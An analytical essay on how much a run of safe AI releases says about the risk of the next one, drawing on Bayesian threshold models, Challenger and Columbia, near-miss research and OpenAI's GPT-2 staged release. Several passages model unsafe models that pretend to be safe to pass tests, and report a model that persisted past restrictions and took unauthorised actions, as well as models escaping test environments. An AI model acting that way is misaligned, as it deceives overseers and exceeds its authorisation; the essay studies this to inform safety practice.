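The same five clean releases double the estimated risk of the next step under one belief, leave it unchanged under another, and cut it by more than two-thirds under the third.

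If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the risk of a disaster in the next ten points rises as the company advances safely. It is one in ten at the start and one in five after 50 points, because T must then lie in the remaining half of the range. On the exponential belief, the risk of the next ten points is always 9.5%, however far the company has come without a disaster, so its record is no evidence about the next step.

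The last belief in the table fits someone who has no idea of the scale and thinks T could be 5 or 500. Getting to 50 safely gives her reason to think that T is large. On this belief, the risk is 1/2 for the first step, 1/3 for the second, 1/7 for the sixth and 1/12 for the eleventh, the same figures that Laplace's rule gives. So a company that uses Laplace's rule is in effect assuming that a stronger model carries the same unknown risk as each of the others.

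The record helps only a little in choosing between these beliefs. The chance of five clean releases was 50% on the first belief in the table, 61% on the exponential one and 17% on the last. The clean releases are therefore evidence against the last belief, which is the only one on which they make the next step look safer. Someone who gave all three beliefs equal weight at the start would put the risk at 23% for the first step and, after five clean releases, 14% for the sixth. She would be right to relax a little, mainly because the clean releases made the most alarming belief less likely.

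Nick Bostrom's story about the dangers of a safe record fits another belief, in which T lies somewhere near general intelligence. Suppose T is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100. The first eight steps then carry no risk, the ninth carries a 50% risk of disaster, and if the ninth goes well, the tenth is certain to end in disaster. The most worried person in the company would have predicted eight clean releases, so they would give her no reason to change her mind.

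A larger step is riskier under every belief in the table. If the sixth release went from 50 to 70 instead of to 60, its risk would be 40% under the first belief, 18% under the exponential one and 25% under the last. A company used to small improvements should therefore expect more risk from a large one, even if it finds its record reassuring.

Treating T as a single sharp level is a drastic simplification. Better safeguards could raise T, and a model might become dangerous in biology long before it does in cybersecurity. The formula also leaves out the possibility that danger grows gradually, as Barnett and his co-authors expect, in which case the company could stop when smaller problems appeared.

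It also leaves out tests that show where a model stands relative to T. When OpenAI cited its models' limitations in 2025, it was claiming that they were below T. That is a better argument than counting launches, but the company has to test it again for every new model.

When Anthropic uses experience with its earlier models as evidence about a new one, it assumes that there is no level of capability between them at which that experience stops being a good guide. The company admits that this assumption may be wrong. A developer could support it by showing that the new model is only a little more capable than the last and that its behaviour has changed as predicted, but the number of earlier releases adds little support.

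### When an unsafe model can pass every test

So far, when a system has failed, the failure has always been visible. But an unsafe model might pass every test, either because it is pretending to be safe, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or because the tests don't cover what it does badly.

Suppose that before testing a new model, a developer thinks there is an 80% chance it is safe, a 15% chance it is openly unsafe and will fail, and a 5% chance it is unsafe but will imitate a safe model and pass. Assume also that a safe model always passes. Out of 100 such models, 85 would pass and 80 of those would be safe, so a pass raises the developer's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 94%. If the chances are instead 70%, 10% and 20%, then 90 models would pass and 70 of those would be safe, so a pass raises the developer's confidence from 70% to 78%.

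Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the same 85 or 90 models would pass each time, and the developer's confidence would never rise above 94% or 78%. The more worrying case also has the higher pass rate, 90% instead of 85%, so a developer that judged its progress by the pass rate would draw the wrong conclusion.

Confidence can rise above the ceiling only if the model passes a test that some of the imitators fail. If a new test caught half of the imitators and no safe models, a pass would raise confidence to 97% in the first case and to about 88% in the second. Passing another test that caught the same half would not raise confidence further.

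Reliability engineers have found much the same limit on confidence in systems that can't deceive anyone. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who suspects that test results come in runs, so that one success makes the next more likely. This could happen because the test cases are all easy, or because the program that checks the answers misses failures. In one example, she is initially 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults, and her worst-case confidence that it is reliable enough rises towards a limit as clean results accumulate. If she will accept only a very small failure rate, this limit is roughly θ/(θ + φ), where θ is her initial confidence that the system is faultless and φ is her initial suspicion that results come in runs. If θ is 80% and φ is 5%, the limit is 94%, the same as for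 the developer with the imitating models.

If the system can't be faultless, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls as clean results accumulate. A system that fails once in 100,000 times should eventually fail a test. If it keeps passing long after a failure should have appeared, the likelier explanation is that the tests can't detect its failures. This is worst-case reasoning, and an assessor who can show that her tests are hard and her checking is sound doesn't have to accept it. But it fits large AI models well, since nobody expects them to be faultless.

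Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can support more confidence than none. Once the tests have caught a failure, the assessor knows that they can detect one, and a long run of clean results after that can bring her close to certainty. She needs much more testing to get there, because each failure also suggests that the system is less reliable than she hoped. An AI developer could get some of the benefit without waiting for a real failure by planting a known flaw in a copy of the model and seeing whether its testers find it. The result would be less useful against a model that was good at deception. Bostrom's AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way would exploit the confidence that testers gain from catching a failure.

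The chance that a model is an imitator probably changes over a series of releases, because an early model may be too weak to imitate anything. Suppose Tarn's third model had an 80% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being openly unsafe and no chance of being an imitator, so passing the tests would show that it was safe. Suppose the chances were 80%, 15% and 5% for the fourth model, and 70%, 10% and 20% for the fifth. All three models pass the same tests with the same results, but Tarn's justified confidence that each is safe falls from 100% to 94% to 78%.

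This problem most affects Anthropic's argument that its newer models probably don't have severe, unnoticed misalignment, because a model would hide misalignment of that sort. To count experience with earlier models as support, the company has to assume that those models behaved well because they were safe, and that the new one is no better at pretending. The first assumption is easier to defend for models that were too weak to recognise a test, but weaker models also resemble the new one less.

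## Do organisations grow careless after repeated success?

Someone who worked through these calculations would often gain only a little confidence from each clean release. Most people who run dangerous technology rely on judgement instead, and some have relaxed far more than the evidence justified. The best-documented case is NASA's space shuttle, which flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

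### Challenger and the damaged seals

Two solid-fuel rockets helped lift each shuttle off the ground. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and fitted two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, at each joint to stop hot gas escaping through the side. The design assumed that gas would never damage the rings. But engineers who took apart the used rockets after early flights sometimes found that gas had eroded them.

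*The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how NASA came to fly with this damage. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she recalls that engineers ran tests after the first case, thought they knew what had happened and accepted it. The next launch went well. A few launches later the damage returned, but the backup ring held, so NASA waived its requirement for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. It now officially accepted minor erosion. Later rings eroded further, but even the worst of them had not failed, so NASA kept widening the limits.

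According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried to fix the problem by packing the joints with heat-resistant putty, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because no disaster has followed. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it, since the latest ring was only slightly more eroded than the previous year's worst. A comparison with the original design would have shown that the joint had never worked as intended.

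Until 1996, the leading explanation for the Challenger disaster was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts, according to the magazine Astronomy. Another common explanation was that managers under pressure to launch knowingly overrode the engineers. Vaughan went through the records and concluded that nobody broke a rule or knowingly risked lives, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. On her account, NASA was complacent, and requiring everyone to follow procedure would not have helped, because everyone already did.

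Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* supports a harsher view. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA managers had known since 1977 that the O-rings sealed poorly in the cold. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers objected, and Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe.

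Both accounts may be right about different decisions. People who accepted a little more erosion each year may have sincerely believed it was safe. A manager who heard the engineers object the night before the launch had a specific warning, and launching anyway was closer to a gamble. But damaged O-rings had held for years, which made that warning easier to dismiss because the engineers now had to show why this flight would be different.

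### Feynman on survival as evidence

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 flights before Challenger's loss did not prove management right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, NASA had a 79% chance of completing them all safely. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

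Feynman found that NASA often accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Officials also drew reassurance from the damage itself. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three".

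Engineers normally say a bridge has a safety factor of three if it could carry three times its expected load. Feynman argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the design has failed and has no safety factor. The crack is a sign of something the designers did not foresee. Nobody understood why some O-rings eroded more than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. NASA's formula for predicting erosion was a curve drawn through scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

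Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, yet Feynman found that NASA's standards for them had slipped in a similar way. Under the original rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also used, engineers could approve an engine for a certain running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. They replaced parts so often that they began applying the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then they found cracks in a fuel pump's turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

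The FAA would have counted a crack as a failure, but NASA allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds, the time at which inspectors had found a crack. NASA defended this limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, since half that time, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long as that one had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that a blade should count as having failed only if it broke right through, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

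Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to replace a blade before it broke. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without losing a blade. But he objected that NASA had relaxed the rule without knowing how fast cracks could grow. NASA also had a reason to keep the limit high, because Challenger was due to fly with an engine that would be close to the limit by the end of the flight.

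### Columbia and the falling foam

NASA redesigned the rocket joints after Challenger and flew 87 missions without losing another crew. In February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had clear enough photographs. Technicians had repaired the damaged tiles when those shuttles returned, and managers had come to regard foam as a maintenance problem.

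In a preface added to her book, Vaughan discussed the similarity between the two decisions. NASA probably had as much reason as any organisation to learn the first lesson. It now watched O-rings closely, but it had not learned to be suspicious of other parts that did not work as designed but had not caused an accident.

Problems can also seem rarer because people stop reporting them. After Columbia, Peter Madsen, a professor of business at Brigham Young University, examined two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), staff were less likely to report near misses (events that could have caused serious harm and did not, partly by luck) when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A manager who counted only the reports could have concluded that flights were becoming safer when staff had in fact grown careless.

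### Near misses in the laboratory

Two lost shuttles are a small sample from one organisation, but experiments can test whether people in general react to near misses this way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had avoided failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and rated both differently from the one who had failed.

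In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, weighing progress against possible damage to its wheels. Everyone saw data on past failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure, but felt safer with the same estimate. Tarn's staff could therefore put the same probability of harm in five successive reports while the people who sign them worry less each time.

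ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) reports that the same researchers also tested a more familiar decision. They asked about 100 people, some of them MBA students, whether they would buy flood insurance for a new house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. The researchers concluded that people mistake good luck for resilience.

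How a near miss is described also affects how many precautions people take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig with a storm approaching. They compared near misses that people see as escapes with those they see as disasters that almost happened. According to a summary by Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, people who see an escape take substantially fewer precautions than people who have heard of no near miss. People who see an almost-disaster take about as many, so even an alarming description mostly just cancels the false reassurance.

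These were hypothetical decisions made by individuals, whereas a real organisation has written standards and specialists whose job is to object. Behaviour outside the laboratory may also differ. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of coastal residents by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996, people in South Carolina prepared for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them, and Hurricane Fran threatened them soon afterwards. Dow and Cutter found no evidence that the false alarm made people less willing to evacuate for Fran.

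It can also be rational to take comfort from a near miss. Sandman imagines workers who have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times without an explosion. A safety expert may know from other plants how often such events end in an accident, so she sees each one as a warning. The workers are still learning how often this happens. If they have seen 100 near misses and no explosion, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such events end in an explosion. They would be right to worry less if the near misses were alike. This defence fits the rover experiment less well, because the people who took more risk there had data on failures and did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

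People can also underestimate a rare danger because they have never experienced it. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked students to choose between gambles. Some students read the odds, while others pressed a button to see sample outcomes, as often as they liked. In one problem, they chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. About a third of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who sampled outcomes.

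The students who sampled typically looked at about 15 outcomes, or about seven for each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, so many of them had good reason to underestimate the risk. An executive who has approved ten launches without a disaster is in much the same position. Asking more experienced colleagues would not correct the error if they had never seen a disaster either.

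### Bridges that grew until they fell

The shuttle was much the same machine on every flight, whereas an AI developer keeps replacing its model with a stronger one. Sandman gives an example closer to the AI case. Nurses sometimes break the rules on protective clothing and usually nobody falls ill, so they learn that breaking the rules does little harm. That is true for most infections they meet, but breaking the same rules could kill them when a patient has Ebola.

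Bridge building may be the closest parallel. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker compared several famous collapses, and the engineer Henry Petroski later brought their argument to a wider public. Engineers would develop a new type of bridge cautiously, find that it worked, and then make it longer, lighter or cheaper. Eventually a force they could safely ignore in the smaller bridges destroyed a larger one.

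Such forces can grow unnoticed because a structure's weight and strength grow at different rates. If engineers double every dimension of a bridge, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of each beam is only four times as large, so each square inch of steel has to support twice as much weight. The designers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating how much heavier it would be. The bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 workers.

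The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the best-known case. By the 1930s, engineers had built several large suspension bridges with increasingly slender decks, and they had a theory that justified this. The theory was right about traffic and steady wind pressure, but wind can also set a light, shallow deck moving, and the movement can then amplify itself. The Tacoma bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet, but its deck girders were only eight feet deep. The deck rippled in the wind from the day the bridge opened in July 1940, and people drove out to enjoy the ride. In November it began to twist, and within hours it fell into the water.

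The Tacoma Narrows Bridge rippled harmlessly for four months before it collapsed, the kind of near miss that Engineers Ireland has suggested structural engineers might use to anticipate failures. Its designers could also have looked to the nineteenth century, when wind wrecked several suspension bridges and engineers learned to stiffen them. Sibly and Walker noticed that major collapses came about 30 years apart, perhaps because a new generation of engineers inherited each design without its inventors' worries. The interval may be a coincidence, since it is based on only a handful of collapses. Their account of how the designs failed is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the dates.

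### Organisations that stayed careful

Many industries have become safer with experience. Flying on a large American airline is among the safest ways to travel, partly because airlines have studied near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of the airlines' record from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but made less use of others.

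Pilots had landed safely at Burbank, California, after steep, fast approaches to a short runway. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet made the same kind of approach, crashed through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The researchers call this a clear case of normalisation of deviance. They add that near misses can be hard to interpret even with good data. In one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, about one and a half times the rate at New York's Kennedy airport. This might mean that Atlanta's controllers were running a greater risk or that they were better at handling aircraft close together.

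In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to avoid accidents despite constant danger, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They called them high reliability organisations. People in them treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one, reward colleagues who report their own mistakes, and in an emergency defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. So success doesn't have to make people careless if they keep looking for failures. But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, which can also come from luck. The shuttle programme might have qualified on its record alone in 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster.

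Better evidence comes from within NASA, where different groups shared the same run of successful flights. Feynman found no decline in standards among the people who checked the shuttle's software. A separate team acted as a hostile customer and tried to break each program. If the team found an error at the final stage, everyone treated it as very serious and traced how it had got through, even though no shuttle had been in danger. The checkers judged the software by these tests and gave it no credit for past flights. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, and Feynman urged NASA to resist.

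The space shuttle's main engines also show that experience can bring improvement while standards decline. Feynman counted 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had found and fixed many of the faults, so NASA had good reason to trust the engines more, but not to stop counting cracks as failures.

Sandman objects that after an accident, investigators search for ignored warnings and almost always find some, but rarely count how often similar warnings were not followed by an accident. This objection applies to most studies of disasters, including Vaughan's. If a tank explodes after three near misses, one would need to know how many other tanks had three near misses and did not explode. If the O-rings had held until NASA introduced a better joint, the same decisions might now be an example of sensible engineering under uncertainty. An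 organisation that stopped work for every oddity would get little done, and LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) raises questions about the dangers of reacting to every weak signal.

The example of the turbine blades partly answers this question. The blades did not cause the Challenger disaster, yet Feynman could show that NASA had weakened its rule for them without understanding why they cracked. He compared the current rule with the original and checked the evidence for each change, which someone could have done in 1985, before the disaster. But the example also supports Sandman's point, because no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. Slipping standards can show that an organisation has become complacent without showing that a disaster is near.

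### What carries over to AI developers

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. The programmer Simon Willison discusses the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI model reading it will follow them. Nobody has a reliable defence, but companies let models act on what they read and increasingly treat the results as trustworthy. Willison had long worried that people would not take the problem seriously until an attack caused large, well-publicised losses.

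Rehberger's essay is mostly about how much companies trust a model's output, and a company that trusts its current model too much could still be strict about releasing the next one. The two decisions overlap in internal deployment, where staff may give a model more access to the company's systems each month because nothing has gone wrong. Rehberger argues by analogy and doesn't measure whether AI companies' standards have slipped. Measuring that would require comparing each version of a company's rules with the one before, as Feynman did for the turbine blades.

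Such a comparison is possible because many developers publish their safety frameworks, which they can change much as NASA changed its rules. Suppose Tarn's framework says that a model must not be able to break into a practice network, and the fifth model breaks into one. Tarn might then decide to count only break-ins to a real company's network. This could be sensible if the practice network was unrealistically easy to break into. But if Tarn had no evidence of that until it wanted to launch, it would be doing what NASA did when it stopped counting cracks as failures.

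An AI developer has some advantages over NASA. It can test a model on thousands of tasks before release and withdraw it afterwards if it has kept control of the weights, whereas nobody could stop the shuttle's solid-fuel rockets once they were burning. It can also record far more events than NASA had flights. But a capable model might behave differently when it is being tested, which O-rings did not. NASA also flew much the same machine each time, while each new model is more capable than the last, so a developer as confident as NASA's managers were in 1985 would have even less justification.

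AI developers will also find it harder to learn the way airlines did. Airlines paid attention to the kinds of near misses that had already caused accidents. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, so a developer that wants to take a near miss seriously has no comparable accident to point to. Aviation experts can estimate how many runway close calls occur for every collision, but nobody knows how many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 would occur for every catastrophe.

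## What is the case for releasing models step by step?

A clean record may be weak evidence about a stronger model, but OpenAI has long argued that keeping models in the laboratory until the developer is sure of them would be more dangerous than releasing them step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, the company said it planned to release weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It would learn from each release, including what was wrong with the model, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right" with a strong one.

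### The argument for many small steps

Testers can only look for problems they have thought of, and users run into the others. In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 through an interface that allowed the company to detect misuse. As it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Human propagandists had often written long articles, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study showed that the length limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

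OpenAI described a more serious case with one of its own models in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and during limited internal use it took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI reports that when it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. It therefore restored limited access.

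A developer can learn much more from a gradual release if its own tests have missed dangerous abilities, because users may reveal them. But the worse its tests are, the less it knows about the risk it is asking those users to take.

People outside the company also need time to learn. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition lets the public and policymakers see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". For example, a school that has dealt with mediocre chatbot essays will be better prepared when chatbots write excellent ones.

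In 2023 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that a company could make the steps much smaller by releasing successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run. Users would get a series of slightly better models instead of an occasional large upgrade. Brockman hoped that releasing models early and often would expose mistaken predictions about what they would do.

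Smaller steps don't by themselves make a company less likely to reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose again that danger begins at an unknown level T, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that models up to 50 have proved harmless. Going from 50 to 60 carries a 20% risk of crossing T, whether the company does it in one release or in ten releases one point apart. But if T lies between 50 and 60, the single large release will overshoot it by five points on average, while the first small release to cross it will overshoot by only half a point on average. The smaller overshoot helps if a model just above T does a small amount of harm that people notice, but not if the first model above T causes a catastrophe.

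The argument for small steps therefore depends on early failures being mild. A weak model can do less damage than a strong one, and people who have seen it fail may take the next warning more seriously. In 2026, after several models had broken out of their test environments, the argument was taken further: disasters were inevitable if models kept improving and nobody learned to make them safe, so it would be better for the disasters to happen sooner, while the models were weaker. Even this was not a recommendation to loosen controls, because an early disaster, such as a hack of every American bank, would still cause enormous suffering.

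The people who suffered would not have agreed to take part. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". A mild failure may not even serve as a warning. NASA's engineers, for example, saw damaged O-rings on flight after flight and grew more comfortable with them.

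### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

The best-known attempt at a gradual release began in February 2019 with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*. The company announced GPT-2, a model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text, but declined to publish it in full. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

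OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers before publishing them.

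By August, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

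The findings in November were more reassuring. In another Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

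According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging academic openness, while people in AI policy largely supported the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that withholding the model might have been right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

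OpenAI couldn't keep others from replicating GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company's plan, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's original announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that everything on OpenAI's list of fears had happened, but mostly much later, with significantly better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings, and he suspected that withholding the model had made others more eager to copy it. By his rough estimate, a model that cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 cost about $250 in 2024, so nobody could have kept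 such models scarce for long.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too powerful for general release. An article in Mint noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had insisted in 2019, as OpenAI's research director, that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. The article said that "this time, he might be right", even though far more powerful models had followed GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon".

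GPT-2 did little known harm, so in that sense it was a false alarm. That doesn't make OpenAI's nine-month wait a mistake, because the company was unsure about the danger and used the time to investigate. The case also has little bearing on Mythos. People who dismissed the fears about GPT-2 were right, but GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing text, whereas Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found severe security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

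### Brundage and the burden of proof

OpenAI gave its own verdict on GPT-2 in March 2025. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company contrasted two views of how AGI might arrive. If it came in a sudden leap, developers could prepare only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which, OpenAI wrote, was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. (*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary on the post, quotes a blunter wording that called the caution "disproportionate".)

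Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He added that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap.

OpenAI's documents from 2019 support Brundage. In explaining why it released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the company cited how easily people could use the model, how soon others might build an equivalent, what misuse it had seen and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Brundage helped write that explanation, so it isn't independent evidence, but he did so almost six years before the dispute. OpenAI may still be right that GPT-2 deserved less caution than it received, but it was wrong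 to present the episode as an alternative to learning step by step.

Brundage was more worried about how the company would use the story. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist and implied that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on them, and that otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". Nolan reported that Brundage called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

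The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way. Suppose one of Tarn's testers sees the fifth model do something odd in a hacking test and needs three weeks to find out whether it is serious. Tarn will launch on schedule if it delays only when someone has shown that a model is dangerous, but it will wait if it launches only when someone has shown that a model is safe enough. There is always little evidence about a new model at first, so the choice of rule can decide many launches before anyone examines the facts. A company that remembers GPT-2 as an embarrassment will also be tempted to demand more evidence from the next person who raises a concern.

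OpenAI's post recommends acting before risks fully materialise and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It does not state the rule Brundage feared. The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards for models that reach the High threshold. Brundage's objection is stronger for dangers the framework doesn't track and for models with ambiguous test results.

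### When a developer learns from a gradual release

A developer can learn from releasing models gradually if weak models fail in similar ways to strong ones, somebody notices the failures, there is enough time to consider them before the next release decision, and they affect that decision. OpenAI's experience only partly meets these conditions.

Some failures carry over from weak models to strong ones. The misuses that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 appeared later with better models, so studying fake news in 2019 was useful preparation. But the model that OpenAI suspended in 2026 failed by persisting where its predecessors had given up. They had behaved well partly because they did not persist, so a longer record of their behaviour would not have shown how the new model would behave. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment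 works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes. He was not convinced that OpenAI's new systems would differ so little from their predecessors. A model that was hiding its aims would no longer resemble its weaker predecessors, which might have had nothing to hide.

How a developer releases a model strongly affects whether anyone notices a failure. After OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it had to rely on public signs of misuse, and quiet misuse would have left few. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could detect misuse directly, though in 2022 it was still asking what kinds of incident it might be missing. It also found social effects much harder to measure than individual violations.

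*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside testers might hesitate to report unflattering results for fear of losing early access. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives access, so that the developer could not exclude its critics.

It is harder to judge whether GPT-2's staged release could have changed OpenAI's decisions. In August 2019 the company said that a partner's findings or malicious use might alter its plan to publish the full model. Neither did, and it published the model roughly on schedule. This may have been the right response to reassuring evidence, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to alarming evidence. The 2026 case is better evidence because the company did suspend access, though that decision was comparatively easy because only a limited number of staff, and no customers, were using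 the model.

Stopping a profitable product would be a harder test. In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but did not specify what evidence would show that they had. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI has since published capability thresholds and withheld models. But if a company can always say that the time for caution is still to come, it may never act, especially if each harmless release makes that time seem further away.

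Even a developer willing to change its release plans needs time to find out whether it should. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI left about three months between GPT-2's stages, but launches have since become more frequent. Developers can also lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI gave people access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

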